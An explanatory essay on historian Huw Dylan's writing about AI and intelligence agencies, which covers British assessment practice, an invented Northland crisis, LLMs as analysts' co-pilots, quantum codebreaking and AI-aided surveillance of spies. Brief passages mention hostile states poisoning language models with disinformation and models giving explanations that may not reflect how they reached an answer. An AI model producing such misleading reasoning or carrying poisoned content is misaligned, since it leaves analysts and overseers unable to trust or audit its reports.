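# Huw Dylan on artificial intelligence and the future of intelligence agencies

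## Huw Dylan's work and how intelligence agencies operate

Huw Dylan is a historian of intelligence who writes, usually with co-authors, about how artificial intelligence (AI) and other new technologies change the work of intelligence agencies. He is Reader in Intelligence and International Security (in Britain, a reader ranks just below a professor) in the Department of War Studies at King's College London. The King's Centre for the Study of Intelligence also lists him as an associated researcher at the Norwegian Intelligence School, which teaches serving intelligence officers.

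Most of Dylan's research concerns the Cold War. He studies deception operations, in which a state feeds an opponent false information so that the opponent acts on it, and covert action, in which a government tries to change events abroad while hiding its role. His articles include one on Operation TIGRESS, a British deception around the country's 1952 atomic test, and another on how Britain used deception to deter the Soviet Union in the early Cold War. His current project, funded by Britain's Arts and Humanities Research Council, is about writers in intelligence.

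### The books

Dylan's first book, *Defence Intelligence and the Cold War* (Dylan, 2014), grew out of his doctorate at Aberystwyth University. It was the first history of the Joint Intelligence Bureau, a little-known British organisation that existed from 1946 to 1964. Major General Kenneth Strong, General Eisenhower's wartime intelligence chief, ran the Bureau. Its staff mapped the Soviet Union for nuclear war, studied the economies of the USSR, China and North Korea, and tried to work out how many bombers and missiles the Soviet Union was building. They also had to fight for their place in Whitehall, the British civil service. Some politicians and officers backed the Bureau, but others saw a central organisation as a threat to the separate intelligence branches of the army, navy and air force. In his doctoral thesis, *The Joint Intelligence Bureau*, Dylan (2010) had called the result a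 compromise between people who wanted to centralise military intelligence fully and people who wanted each service to keep its own.

Much of this history is therefore about offices and procedures, and about who holds the information, who judges it, and who resents the arrangement. The later work on AI similarly deals more with where a new tool fits in an organisation and who checks its output than with how engineers build it.

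The second book, *The CIA and the Pursuit of Security* (Dylan, Gioe and Goodman, 2020), tells the story of the US Central Intelligence Agency through its declassified documents, with a commentary on each. Its 25 chapters run from the agency's creation in 1947 to the first Trump administration. One chapter deals with innovation, and its title suggests a range from Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957, to Silicon Valley, and from Venona, the American decryption of Soviet wartime messages, to Vault 7, the CIA hacking tools that WikiLeaks published in 2017.

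### The co-authors and the works on technology

Dylan has written most of his work on technology with other people, and the credit belongs to them as well.

David V. Gioe is a historian and a visiting professor at King's. According to the King's Centre for the Study of Intelligence, his 25 years of public service included time in the CIA, the FBI, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the US Navy. Michael Goodman, the third author of the CIA book, is a professor at King's College London and has been the official historian of the Joint Intelligence Committee, the central body in the British intelligence system. Joe Devanny, a senior lecturer in national security studies at King's College London, writes on cyber strategy and worked for the UK government before his academic career. Elena Grossfeld is a doctoral researcher on the Russian intelligence services, and Dylan is one of her two supervisors.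 According to the Centre, she started out as a software engineer and then moved into cybersecurity. Nicholas Stivang wrote the 2025 article on emerging technologies with Dylan. Thomas Maguire, an assistant professor at Leiden University, studies propaganda and how governments disclose intelligence to get what they want.

The main works that bear on technology are these:

- 2022: *Secret Intelligence and Public Diplomacy in the War in Ukraine*, by Dylan and Maguire, in the journal *Survival*. It concerns public intelligence, meaning intelligence that a government deliberately publishes to influence opinion or events.
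- November 2023: *Generative AI and Intelligence Assessment*, by Dylan, Grossfeld and Devanny, in the *RUSI Journal*, which belongs to the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank in London.
- September 2025: *Revisionist future*, by Dylan and Grossfeld, in *Dialogues on Digital Society*, on Russian attempts to corrupt AI language models.
- October 2025: *Emerging technologies and national security intelligence*, by Dylan and Stivang, in *Intelligence and National Security*.

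Gioe is missing from this list because he has published on technology mainly alone or with other co-authors. He wrote a chapter on human intelligence in the cyber age for a 2017 handbook that Dylan co-edited, and a 2025 article on spying in the digital age with Tony Manganello. Dylan also still writes on subjects other than AI. In September 2026, he and Grossfeld published an article on how Donald Trump has undermined American intelligence.

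### From a question to an answer: an invented case

The arguments in these works are about particular steps in intelligence work, so it helps to follow one case from beginning to end. Suppose a country, Northland, starts moving troops towards its border with Southland, which is friendly to Britain. Northland's government says the troops are on exercise. British ministers want to know whether an invasion is coming.

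Intelligence work starts with setting priorities, because no agency can listen to everyone or recruit everywhere. A UK government booklet from around 2000 said that the Joint Intelligence Committee drew up requirements, ministers approved them, and the agencies chose their targets accordingly. In this case, giving Northland's army higher priority means giving something else less.

Then comes collection, which means obtaining the information. It can come from several kinds of source:

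- Human intelligence, or HUMINT, comes from people, especially secretly recruited agents. A case officer (an intelligence officer who recruits and handles agents) from the Secret Intelligence Service, better known as MI6, meets a colonel on Northland's general staff. The colonel reports that commanders at the border have received sealed orders.
- Signals intelligence, or SIGINT, comes from intercepting communications and other electronic signals. GCHQ, the British agency that does this, picks up messages in which a tank division asks for far more fuel than an exercise would need.
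- Open-source intelligence, or OSINT, comes from material that anyone can find or buy. Villagers post videos of trains loaded with armoured vehicles. A commercial satellite company sells a picture of a new field hospital.

Government satellites supply images of their own, and Defence Intelligence, the intelligence arm of the Ministry of Defence, counts the vehicles in them.

None of this evidence is conclusive. The colonel may be repeating gossip, or Northland's security service may have caught him and told him what to say. Quartermasters often order too much fuel, and a large exercise might well include a hospital. Northland may also be staging the trains and radio messages to frighten Southland into concessions without fighting. Dylan studies this last possibility as a historian of deception. More reports do not always help analysts reach the right answer, because an opponent who knows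 how the other side collects intelligence can supply false evidence to several kinds of source at once.

Somebody therefore has to judge what the material means. The British government divides this work in two. The Joint Intelligence Organisation, the Cabinet Office body that writes most of the national assessments, compares analysis to finding the pieces of a jigsaw and fitting them together. Assessment is an understanding of the whole picture, even with pieces missing, and it adds what the Organisation calls the "so what?" for the person who has to decide. (Outside government, and in much of Dylan's own writing, people use "analysis" and "assessment" almost interchangeably.)

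In the Northland case, analysis might establish that five divisions stand within a day's drive of the border and have supplies for three weeks. The assessment would go further and draw conclusions that no intercepted message contains: Northland could attack within ten days, its president has probably not yet decided to, and British citizens in Southland should leave now because the airport would close in the first hours. The word "probably" matters because a minister may act differently on a 60 per cent chance than on a 90 per cent one. British analysts share a scale, the PHIA Yardstick, that ties such words to ranges of probability. PHIA is the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, an official who looks after standards for more than 1,700 analysts across government.

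### The Joint Intelligence Committee

The Northland paper would normally go to the Joint Intelligence Committee before it reaches the prime minister. There, senior people from across government review the draft, argue over it and endorse a final version. The committee's chair also heads the Joint Intelligence Organisation. The Cabinet Office's *National Security and Intelligence* page lists Dame Madeleine Alessandri as the current chair.

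The meeting brings people with different kinds of knowledge together to discuss the same draft. A diplomat may know that Northland's president has bluffed before, while a defence official may answer that the army has never before moved its hospitals. If they can't agree, the text should show how uncertain the judgement is. The paper draws on "all-source" material, which includes the colonel's report, the intercepts, the embassy's telegrams and the villagers' videos. An academic who has studied Northland for thirty years may also be consulted.

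Besides approving papers, the Joint Intelligence Committee is officially tasked with giving early warning of threats and opportunities, and its chair has a specific duty to see that warning works. The Committee also helps set priorities for collection. If the Northland paper says that the president's intentions are unknown, the agencies go back and look for a source who knows them. The Committee also maintains relations with foreign intelligence organisations and considers how much of its product they may see.

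The finished assessment goes to the prime minister, the National Security Council (the committee of senior ministers that deals with foreign policy and defence) and senior officials. They decide what to do about Northland. The assessors do not recommend measures such as sanctions or a naval deployment, because people who have argued for a policy find it harder to report that it is failing. This process can still produce wrong answers. The Committee's judgements about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion went through the same stages and were wrong.

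Secrecy often protects the source more than the news. Everyone can see that Northland's troops have moved. But if Northland learns that Britain knows about the sealed orders, its security service can list the few officers who knew of them, and the colonel is in danger. If it learns that GCHQ read the fuel requests, it will change its codes, and Britain will lose access to its messages when it needs them most. So the full assessment goes only to readers with the right clearance, and a wider circle may get a version with the details of the sources removed. Ministers may still decide to publish part of it, to warn Southland or to discredit Northland's cover story. Dylan and Maguire examined this choice in the case of Ukraine.

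### Generative AI and large language models

Agencies have for years used AI in this process to translate foreign speech, recognise voices and reduce intercepted internet traffic to an amount that people can read. These systems sort or convert existing material, and a person then reads the result and writes the report.

Generative AI produces new text, images, sound and video. A large language model, or LLM, produces text in answer to a request, and ChatGPT is the best-known product built on one. An LLM's developers start with an enormous quantity of writing, much of it from the internet, and cut it into tokens, each a word or part of a word. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a passage, and a program adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers, or parameters, to make the right token more probable. Further training then makes the model better at following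 instructions. The model answers a user's request, or prompt, one token at a time, with each token depending on the prompt and the tokens already produced.

An analyst on the Northland desk could give such a system four hundred reports and ask for a timeline, a profile of the tank division's commander, or a first draft of the assessment itself. The last request is new, because earlier AI mostly affected collection and sorting, while people still wrote the judgements. Dylan, Grossfeld and Devanny argued that AI should be a "co-pilot" at this stage, assisting a human analyst who remains responsible for the judgement.

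### Why a historian writes about AI

Dylan and Stivang (2025) begin from the claim that intelligence work "shapes and is shaped in turn by emerging technologies", and regard AI as the current example of this mutual influence. Two years earlier, Dylan, Grossfeld and Devanny made the same point with examples from British history, and identified electronics and computing as the field where the link is perhaps clearest.

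Their main example is Bletchley Park, the country house where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. The Germans enciphered much of their radio traffic on the Enigma machine, whose settings changed regularly and allowed too many combinations to try by hand. The codebreakers used electromechanical machines called bombes to search for the right setting. Engineers also built Colossus, one of the first electronic computers, to help break a different German cipher, Lorenz. The demands of intelligence drove this technology forward in secret, and for decades few outsiders knew how far it had advanced.

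GCHQ, which descends from the Bletchley organisation, is the other example. It originally intercepted analogue radio and telephone signals, and had to remake itself when the outside world moved to digital networks. Dylan and his co-authors consider this transformation successful and note that GCHQ now describes itself as an "intelligence, security and cyber agency".

In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, an article in the CIA's own journal, former CIA case officer Mulligan (2026) notes that the agency was worrying about Soviet advances in "artificial-intelligence" as early as 1964.

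Generative AI looks more like GCHQ's experience than like Colossus. At Bletchley the state built machines that nobody could buy, whereas private companies built the language models that started the present debate. The public was using ChatGPT while officials were still working out what it might do for them. Dylan, Grossfeld and Devanny describe agencies as both inventors and frequent early adopters. But an agency that adopts a commercial model has less say over its design, and has to ask what material it was trained on and who else can access the data.

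## How new technology changes the collection of secrets, and how fast

In their 2025 article, Dylan and Stivang identify AI and quantum technologies as the emerging technologies they expect to affect intelligence work most over the medium term. Quantum technologies use the behaviour of atoms and single particles to compute, measure or communicate. Dylan and Stivang also expect a new generation of data-generating technologies to spread through society and catalyse the effect of both. They argue that elements of these technologies have already disrupted core features of intelligence work, but they expect "gradual development, rather than abrupt change" over the medium term.

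Both claims can be true. GCHQ's move from analogue radio to digital networks changed most of what the agency did, and it took years. But the forecast is loose, because Dylan and Stivang do not say in their abstract how many years "medium-term" means or which features they think have already changed. A fair test has to examine what each technology does to collection separately from how quickly agencies and their opponents adopt it.

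### Sorting and translating intercepts

Suppose GCHQ intercepts 200,000 calls a day from Northland's army and employs thirty linguists who can follow them. If each linguist gets through a hundred calls a day, the agency hears 1.5 per cent of what it collects. AI can choose better calls for them. Software transcribes and translates the speech, and another program scores each call for its likely value. The linguists still listen to 3,000 calls a day, but these are now the calls with the highest scores.

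Older scoring systems searched calls for words on a list. They would miss a quartermaster who says "milk" when he means diesel, whereas a language model may pick out his call because a tank division has no use for forty tonnes of milk. But if the software mistranslates a call and gives it a low score, nobody listens to it or knows what they missed. The agency can estimate how often this happens by having its linguists check a random sample of low-scoring calls, which leaves them less time for the promising ones.

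According to *Intelligence in a Transparent World*, a chapter from the Washington think tank CSIS, access to information used to be rare, but information is now easy to get and takes a lot of resources to process. *The US Intelligence Community, Global Security, and AI*, an article that describes American analysts as struggling with "data smog", says this is why US agencies first turned to AI. The agencies have since looked for uses at every other stage of intelligence work.

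An opponent can use AI to make the sorting harder. Mulligan, the former CIA case officer, imagines a country that produces ten deepfake phone calls for every real call of intelligence value. GCHQ's software would then pass on eleven calls, ten of them containing carefully written lies. Mulligan thinks this could make signals intelligence useless or even harmful. The deception would also be difficult to keep up, because Northland's fakes would have to agree with one another and with what satellites can see, and its own officers would have to know which orders to ignore.

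### Quantum computers and encryption

Sorting helps only with messages that an agency can read, and encryption protects much of the important traffic. Two computers that have never been in contact can agree on a secret key over an open line because some calculations are easy to do but very hard to reverse. In RSA, for example, an ordinary computer can easily multiply two large prime numbers but cannot recover them from a 600-digit product in any useful time.

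In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a way for a quantum computer to factor very large numbers. To factor 15, for example, one can divide successive powers of 7 by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then they repeat, so the pattern is four steps long. Half of four is two, and 7² is 49. The numbers on either side of 49 are 48 and 50. The largest factor 48 shares with 15 is 3, and the largest 50 shares with it is 5, so 15 is 3 × 5. For a very large number, an ordinary computer can't find the length of the pattern in any practical time. A big and reliable enough quantum computer could, and a related method would break the elliptic-curve systems that protect much other traffic.

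This affects collection before anyone builds the machine, because an agency can record encrypted messages now and keep them until it can read them. The Americans did something similar with Venona, which continued long after the war and identified Soviet agents. If Northland stores a British message that identifies the colonel, he may still be living in Northland when its computers can decrypt the message.

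Governments can defend against quantum codebreaking by switching to encryption based on mathematical problems that no known quantum method solves quickly. Ordinary computers can run this encryption, and the US standards institute published its first standards for it in 2024. Switching in time protects new messages, but not those an opponent has already recorded.

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Military and Security Dimensions of Quantum Technologies* (2025) describes these technologies as moving rapidly out of the laboratory, with consequences for sensing and timing as well as encryption. The US Defense Intelligence Agency judged in 2025 that quantum sensors and communications were progressing faster than quantum computing, according to The Quantum Insider's *U.S. Defense Intelligence Flags Rivals’ Growing Military Use of Quantum Tech*. The agency also reported that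 China and Russia were expanding city-scale quantum networks. Such a network can send an encryption key as single particles of light. Intercepting the particles disturbs them, so the sender and receiver can detect an eavesdropper. These networks would deny an agency like GCHQ messages that it might otherwise have read.

AI may also threaten encryption in its own right. Mulligan suggested that it might find flaws in how programmers had implemented a cipher, help attackers trick people into giving up their passwords, or even undermine the mathematics behind encryption. Mathematical attacks can come suddenly. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, two researchers in Belgium, broke SIKE, a candidate for the new quantum-resistant standards. Experts had reviewed SIKE in public since 2017, yet an ordinary computer broke its smallest version in about an hour.

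Castryck and Decru worked without AI. But if AI systems learn to find such flaws, AI and quantum computers, the two technologies that Dylan and Stivang name, will weaken encryption together. Governments are replacing their ciphers because of quantum computers, and AI could break some of the replacements. Associated Press' *British spy chief warns of AI's 'catastrophic risks' and cyber disruption ahead* (2026) reported that in the first week of December 2026 the US National Security Agency, GCHQ's counterpart, warned that AI could undermine the digital defences of banks and governments.

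### Cameras, phones and the surveillance of spies

Human intelligence faces a more physical problem, because the MI6 officer who meets the colonel in Northland's capital has to arrive without being followed. Following a trained officer used to take several teams with vehicles, and only the most capable security services could do it regularly. Mulligan explains how cameras and AI make this cheaper. Cameras outside the homes and offices of suspected spies record when they come and go, and software recognises their faces and learns their habits. Cheap drones can follow each officer day and night and cover every exit when one of them enters a building. If the officer brushes past a stranger in the street, a program can flag a possible handover, identify the stranger by his face and have him watched too.

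The recordings also last. The journalist David Ignatius, whom Mulligan quotes, points out that a case officer and an agent can visit the same dead drop (a hiding place for messages or packages) a week apart and still both appear on camera. An officer's phone also creates a record, because the network keeps registering its location. If the officer switches it off before each meeting, the gaps may form a pattern too. Security services have had more footage and phone data than they could examine, and AI examines it for them. This fits Dylan and Stivang's claim that each new data-generating technology, such as a camera or sensor, makes AI more useful to whoever controls the data.

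Mulligan sees limits to this, because no security service can investigate every paper cup dropped in a city to find the rare one with a spy's memory card glued inside. It can, however, investigate every cup dropped by a known or suspected intelligence officer. Mulligan therefore expects cover to matter more, and suggests a larger role for officers who pose as something other than diplomats. He recalls Harold Nicholson, a CIA instructor who sold the names of trainees to Moscow. The agency could manage the damage then, but Mulligan thinks a similar leak could now be catastrophic.

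Cover identities also depend on data, which weakens the remedy. Someone posing as a forty-year-old engineer needs old photographs, former colleagues and a credit history, and a border camera may match her face to a visit she made under another name.

Case officers can use the same tools. An AI system can suggest a quiet meeting place or a route that would expose anyone following them, though Northland's security service can run similar software and predict the choice. Mulligan advises keeping some idiosyncratic human judgement in the plan. He also proposes that officers rehearse meetings with a secure language model, which could advise them on how to persuade a particular agent. An AI system might hold the first conversation with people who walk into an embassy offering secrets, because most of them are useless and some are dangerous.

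Dylan is more hopeful about checking whether agents tell the truth. He cites a system that told liars from truth-tellers with 98 per cent accuracy in a laboratory, but expects it to do worse in the field. Even at 98 per cent, a service with 95 honest agents and five liars would wrongly accuse about two of the honest ones. Dishonest agents also have new tools. An agent who has lost his access to secrets can run a language model on his own computer, give it his past reports and his colleagues' names, and have it invent new reports. He can also forge photographs and documents at home, which used to require the help of an intelligence service.

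### Why human sources may gain value

Mulligan nevertheless concludes that AI will make human intelligence more important, partly for economic reasons. Only states with space programmes used to be able to photograph the earth from orbit, but now anybody can order a commercial satellite image that shows details about 30 centimetres across. He argues that as AI makes other technical collection cheap too, such collection will give each country less of an advantage over its rivals.

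He compares this with betting on horses. In the 1980s a few gamblers made fortunes by using statistics to beat people who relied on instinct. Then every serious gambler bought the same data, the odds came to reflect it, and the advantage went back to those who could see that a horse was slightly lame. For an intelligence agency, the equivalent is information that technical collection cannot reach, such as the intentions of Northland's president or the contents of a computer that isn't connected to any network.

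Human agents can help identify fake phone calls. If GCHQ intercepts a call between two generals in Northland, an agent on the general staff may be able to confirm that they spoke, even if he doesn't know what they said. Mulligan also argues that passing messages by hand will regain its value as voices and videos become easier to fake and encryption becomes less certain. A dead drop gives the case officer some confidence that the message came from the agent.

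Mulligan considers these arguments largely independent, so if one failed, the others would still hold. However, they all require agents and case officers who can still communicate without getting caught, and his own account of cameras and drones shows why that is becoming harder. His claim could still hold if human intelligence became scarcer overall, because it is about the value of each additional report. An agency could have fewer good agents and find each one more valuable than ever. The argument also assumes that people will still have access to important information, which is less certain if governments hand more of their work to AI systems.

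Other writers on human spying also expect it to adapt. *Smart new world* (2025), by David Gioe and Tony Manganello, examines how digital advances affect secret human sources, and its subtitle refers to "adapting" human intelligence for the digital age. *The Digital Case Officer* (2025), by the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, is more dramatic, describing AI and related technologies as both an "existential challenge" to traditional human intelligence and a rare opportunity to remake it.

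### Revolution or gradual change

Historians of intelligence were debating whether new technology brings evolution or revolution before language models became the subject. Gioe, Goodman and Stevens subtitled *Intelligence in the Cyber Era* "Evolution or Revolution?" Anthony Vinci, a former chief technology officer of the US agency that analyses satellite imagery, favours revolution this time, and published a book called *The Fourth Intelligence Revolution*. Small Wars Journal's *The New Era of Global Espionage* (2026) summarises an interview in which he gave his reasons. He said that intelligence now covers farming, genetics and the economy as well as armies and governments. Agencies are also bringing AI into every stage of their work, and he expects both the United States and its opponents to use AI spies eventually. He added that everyone has become a target, citing Salt Typhoon, a group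 of hackers aligned with China who broke into American telephone companies and, by his account, took data from nearly every American's phone.

Vinci wants American agencies to "go all in". AI would collect, process and analyse information and deliver the results, while people checked its work much as senior analysts check the work of juniors. This goes well beyond the co-pilot role that Dylan, Grossfeld and Devanny have in mind for AI. That Vinci needs to recommend it also suggests that agencies are not yet doing it. Salt Typhoon is better evidence of abrupt change, but it shows the effect of hacking on an enormous scale, which does not depend on AI.

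A plan from people close to the CIA is similarly far from present practice. In *Emergent Intelligence*, Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen (2025) propose replacing the intelligence cycle, the sequence of collection, processing, analysis and dissemination that American agencies have followed for more than 80 years. Grunspan used to direct the CIA's Digital Futures office, and the other two work on the agency's digital and AI strategy. Under their plan, teams of people and AI systems would carry out all four steps at once, share what they learn directly, and make decisions within their own missions without asking superiors.

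Grunspan and colleagues describe three phases. In the first, AI automates repetitive tasks while officers check its output. In the second, it works with officers, combining many sources and helping to form hypotheses. In the third, it monitors world events, finds opportunities to influence an adversary's behaviour and exploits some of them autonomously, while people concentrate on oversight and final decisions. Grunspan and colleagues give no dates, and they acknowledge that the plan relies heavily on substantial advances in AI. Their first phase looks much like the gradual development that Dylan and Stivang expect.

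The last phase would break with past practice, and not only for technical reasons. Russo (2026) objects in *Emergent Intelligence or Emergent Advocacy?* that it risks blurring the line between analysing events and advocating a policy. It would also conflict with the British rule that assessors do not recommend policy. For example, the team that designed an operation to influence Northland's president would also judge whether he had changed his mind.

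Cyber-attacks that use AI are stronger evidence for abrupt change. Breaking into a computer network is a way to collect intelligence, and often makes codebreaking unnecessary because the intruder can copy a document before anyone encrypts it. In the first week of December 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, revealed that an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions had been "AI-enabled". The Associated Press reported that some of the department's services were still offline a week after the attack.

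An attacker who wants to disrupt a department doesn't need to go unnoticed, but a spy agency has to stay hidden inside the network, perhaps for years. The attack is therefore better evidence of the danger to British systems than of AI's ability to collect secrets.

Senior British officials also describe a fast-growing threat. Lieutenant General Matthew Jones, who runs Defence Intelligence, referred to an "exponential rise" in AI-driven cyber-attacks (Jones, 2026, *Chief of Defence Intelligence speech at Cambridge Intelligence Seminar*). Blaise Metreweli, the chief of MI6, told the Doha Forum in Qatar on 5 December that technology "makes deception cheap" and is speeding up every threat (Metreweli, 2026, *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 5 December 2026*). Associated Press reported that she also spoke of "unprecedented leaps" in AI's abilities and called recursive self-improvement,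 in which AI systems build better AI systems, imminent. She described MI6 as an early adopter of AI but wanted people involved in all key decisions.

How agencies use such systems depends on legal approval, security work and training, which move more slowly than the technology. In Britain, hacking a foreign network for intelligence usually requires a minister's warrant and a judge's approval. Security staff have to get a commercial model onto a classified network and make sure nothing leaks back to its maker, and agencies have to train their officers. Van Puyvelde and Oling (2025), in *Public-private collaboration and the digital transformation of intelligence*, find it impractical for governments to develop advanced digital technology alone, so agencies have to work with companies whose priorities may differ from theirs. *The US Intelligence Community, Global Security, and AI* goes further,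 concluding that American agencies will not be able to exploit AI's full potential and that talk of a revolution is premature.

But agencies sometimes move quickly. *Spy vs. AI*, an essay from CISAC, Stanford University's security studies centre, recalls that in the early 1950s the United States could not see into the Soviet Union and decided to build the U-2 spy plane. Within a few years it was bringing back vital intelligence. The government had one urgent problem that an aeroplane could solve without changing how every analyst worked. An AI system that searches intercepts could probably arrive as quickly, but the reorganisation that Grunspan and her colleagues want would take much longer.

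Dylan and Stivang's forecast is therefore more convincing about how agencies organise their own work than about the conditions in which they collect secrets, because the agencies' opponents also have AI and can use it without London's approval. If Northland's cameras start recognising British officers, or a cipher fails, MI6 has to find another way to reach the colonel at once, whatever stage its own AI plans have reached.

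## Generative AI as an assistant to intelligence analysts

Dylan, Grossfeld and Devanny proposed an AI "co-pilot" for intelligence analysts in *Generative AI and Intelligence Assessment*, published in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release. They gave this advice only "for now" and warned that even the technology's near-term effects were hard to forecast.

British analysts already had some help from an AI system called INDEX, which let them search government and outside reports and could extract and summarise the main points. Sir Simon Gass, who had just retired as chair of the Joint Intelligence Committee, said in June 2023 that "we're in the foothills of this".

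### What the co-pilot would do

The simplest tasks that Dylan and his co-authors proposed for an LLM are those of a research assistant. It could prepare timelines, profiles and first drafts, summarise the background to a dispute, or bring in recent academic work. An expert would then check the result, much as specialists from across Whitehall already review drafts together in Current Intelligence Groups.

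Dylan and his co-authors also wanted analysts to use LLMs to test their own work. A model could search for evidence against a key judgement, or read years of old reports to find assumptions that have become accepted wisdom. It could also write a "red-team" assessment, which argues for a rival conclusion. They hoped that this would expose some of the biases that have contributed to past intelligence failures.

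A model can help an analyst search for evidence against her own judgement. Suppose the draft on Northland says that the president has probably not yet decided to attack, and the analyst puts the chance that he has at 30 per cent. She gives the model all four hundred reports and asks for anything that would be surprising if her judgement were right. Within minutes it lists five items. One that she had overlooked, in report 212, is a delivery of blood to the new field hospital. The delivery is surprising because donated red cells keep for about six weeks and an exercise should need very few of them.

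She estimates that Northland would send blood in 60 per cent of cases where the president had decided to attack and 10 per cent of cases where he hadn't. Out of a hundred situations like this one, he would have decided in 30, and blood would arrive in 18 of those. He would not have decided in the other 70, and blood would arrive in 7 of them. So he has decided in 18 of the 25 situations where blood arrives, or 72 per cent. The draft now has to say that he probably has decided.

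But perhaps this president would send blood to make a bluff convincing. If she raises the 10 per cent to 40, blood arrives in 28 of the 70 situations, and the chance that he has decided is only 18 in 46, or 39 per cent. The model found the report, but the conclusion depends on how well somebody understands the president.

Agencies probably now use AI for at least the simpler tasks. *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, a November 2026 report by the London campaign group Privacy International, lists summarisation, translation, sentiment analysis and profiling among the likely uses. It also quotes the heads of the CIA and MI6, who said in 2024 that they used AI for activities "from summarisation to ideation". They also mentioned red-teaming, by which they meant testing whether their operations would stay secret, not writing a rival assessment.

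The evidence for all this is thin. Privacy International explains in *What are the dangers of Intelligence Agencies using AI tools for surveillance?* that it relied on officials' speeches and the practices of police forces and foreign agencies because British freedom of information law does not cover the intelligence agencies. Its findings make it likely that British agencies use such assistants, but give little evidence of which judgements analysts trust them with.

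Dylan and his co-authors worried mainly about agencies adopting AI too fast. In *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) pointed out that delay also carries risks. GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation had commissioned the study from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. British standards require assessments to cover the available material comprehensively, but people can no longer read all of it, so an organisation that refuses to use AI may fall short of the standard and miss a warning.

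### Hallucination and the cost of checking

An LLM produces plausible text, which may have no basis in its sources or in reality. Dylan and his co-authors gave the example of academic work in which chatbots had supplied footnotes to web pages that didn't exist. In the Northland search, one of the model's five items might cite report 417, which the analyst would notice at once because there are only four hundred reports. Another item might quote the colonel as saying "the decision is final", when he was talking about the date of the exercise. This error is harder to catch, because the report exists and contains those words.

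Dylan and his co-authors therefore wanted analysts to check the underlying sources every time. They called the result a paradox, because the technology saves time but the checking creates more work.

The paradox is worse for some tasks than for others. At five minutes each, the four hundred reports would take the analyst 33 hours to read, whereas she can check five items in half an hour, though she also has to sample the reports that the model passed over, as GCHQ's linguists would with low-scoring calls. A draft assessment saves her much less time, if any. If it contains sixty factual statements and each takes ten minutes to trace, she spends ten hours checking a paper that she might have written in eight.

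Hughes and colleagues cite an American estimate that AI could save an analyst more than 45 days a year on tasks such as transcription and research. The estimate dates from 2019, before analysts had chatbots, so it does not account for the time they would spend tracing a chatbot's statements to their sources.

Since 2023 developers have connected LLMs to search tools and document stores, so that answers can link each statement to a source passage. This makes invented sources easy to spot, though a link doesn't guarantee that the passage supports the statement. Privacy International still considers hallucination a danger, especially where AI helps to identify suspects, but outsiders don't know how often the agencies' own systems make errors.

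More reliable models also make people less careful. An analyst who has found only one mistake in five hundred statements may stop checking. Hallucination is now a weaker reason to keep LLMs away from analysts, but it is still a good reason to make checking compulsory.

### Bias, opaque reasoning and classified networks

A model also inherits the biases of its training material. Dylan and his co-authors noted that it may absorb the dominant account of a subject, or the account dominant in one language. For example, if most of the English writing about Northland comes from exiles who hate its government, a model may describe the president as more reckless than he is. Dylan and his co-authors also expected hostile states to flood the web with disinformation and to poison the models, and Russia has since tried to influence LLMs' output. Better reasoning does not remove this danger, because a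 model can reason well from false material.

Their objection about opaque reasoning is still valid too. An LLM passes its input through many layers of calculation, and no single step corresponds to a reason that an analyst could inspect. Intelligence assessment needs a record that others can audit. After the Iraq war, Lord Butler's inquiry could trace judgements about weapons back to particular agents and ask how reliable those agents had been. A model can list reasons when asked, but the list is also generated text and may not describe how the model reached its answer. In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, still described AI systems as opaque "black boxes".

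Analysts can partly solve this problem by auditing the evidence. If the draft says that blood reached the hospital, anyone with clearance can open report 212 to check. Analysts will find it harder to audit how a model weighed the blood against the president's history of bluffing. The analyst's estimate of 10 per cent was only a guess, but it was written down, so a colleague could argue that it should be 40.

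Officials who use assessments seem to have noticed this difference. Hughes and colleagues interviewed people across government between June 2023 and January 2024 and ran a simulated crisis with senior officials. Without a robust process for assuring AI systems, decision-makers generally trusted AI more to identify events than to explain what caused them. They also trusted its findings more when other sources supported them. Their views may have changed since, because they had known about chatbots for little more than a year at the time.

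Hughes and colleagues recommended a formal accreditation programme for AI systems and standard wording for describing their limitations. They left responsibility with the body that writes the assessment, as Dylan and his co-authors had.

The separation of classified networks from the internet has become less of an obstacle. An LLM is most useful in a fast-moving crisis if it can read the latest news, but secret reports have to stay on closed networks. An opponent who saw the analysts' questions would also learn what Britain was trying to find out. Dylan and his co-authors considered such problems solvable. An agency can run a copy of a model inside its own network and bring public material in without letting anything out. Commercial cloud companies were working with the agencies before ChatGPT existed. Privacy International cites a 2021 *Financial Times* report that Amazon Web Services had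 a contract to host data for the British agencies.

Secrecy is harder to manage inside the closed network. If a model has been given the colonel's reports and then drafts a summary for a wider group, it may include a detail that only the colonel could have known.

### Whether a model can offer insight

Dylan and his co-authors also doubted that LLMs could be more than derivative. They asked whether a model that learns from existing material would reach inherently conservative conclusions, and whether it could offer anything like imagination. Such limits would be a serious weakness in intelligence work, where the most important warnings often concern unprecedented events.

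Dylan and his co-authors contrasted this with the philosopher and historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin's "sense of reality", an empathetic understanding that historians use to interpret the past. Berlin had done similar work for the government during the Second World War, when he wrote reports on American politics from the British embassy in Washington. They thought the purpose of automating routine work was to give analysts more time to use this sense, along with knowledge that they can't easily write down.

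The doubt about originality has become harder to defend. Robert de Neufville, an experienced forecaster, shared it in 2025, when he thought LLMs were poor at producing insights near the frontiers of knowledge. He withdrew it in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) because models can now solve important open problems in mathematics. He works with a company that makes AI forecasters, so he has an interest in their success.

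Mathematicians can check a proof, however, while analysts often have to judge what a president intends without ever learning whether they were right. Forecasting contests are a closer test of this kind of judgment. The site Metaculus compares AI "bots" with professional human forecasters by having both give probabilities for events that later happen or don't. Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. The professionals had led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

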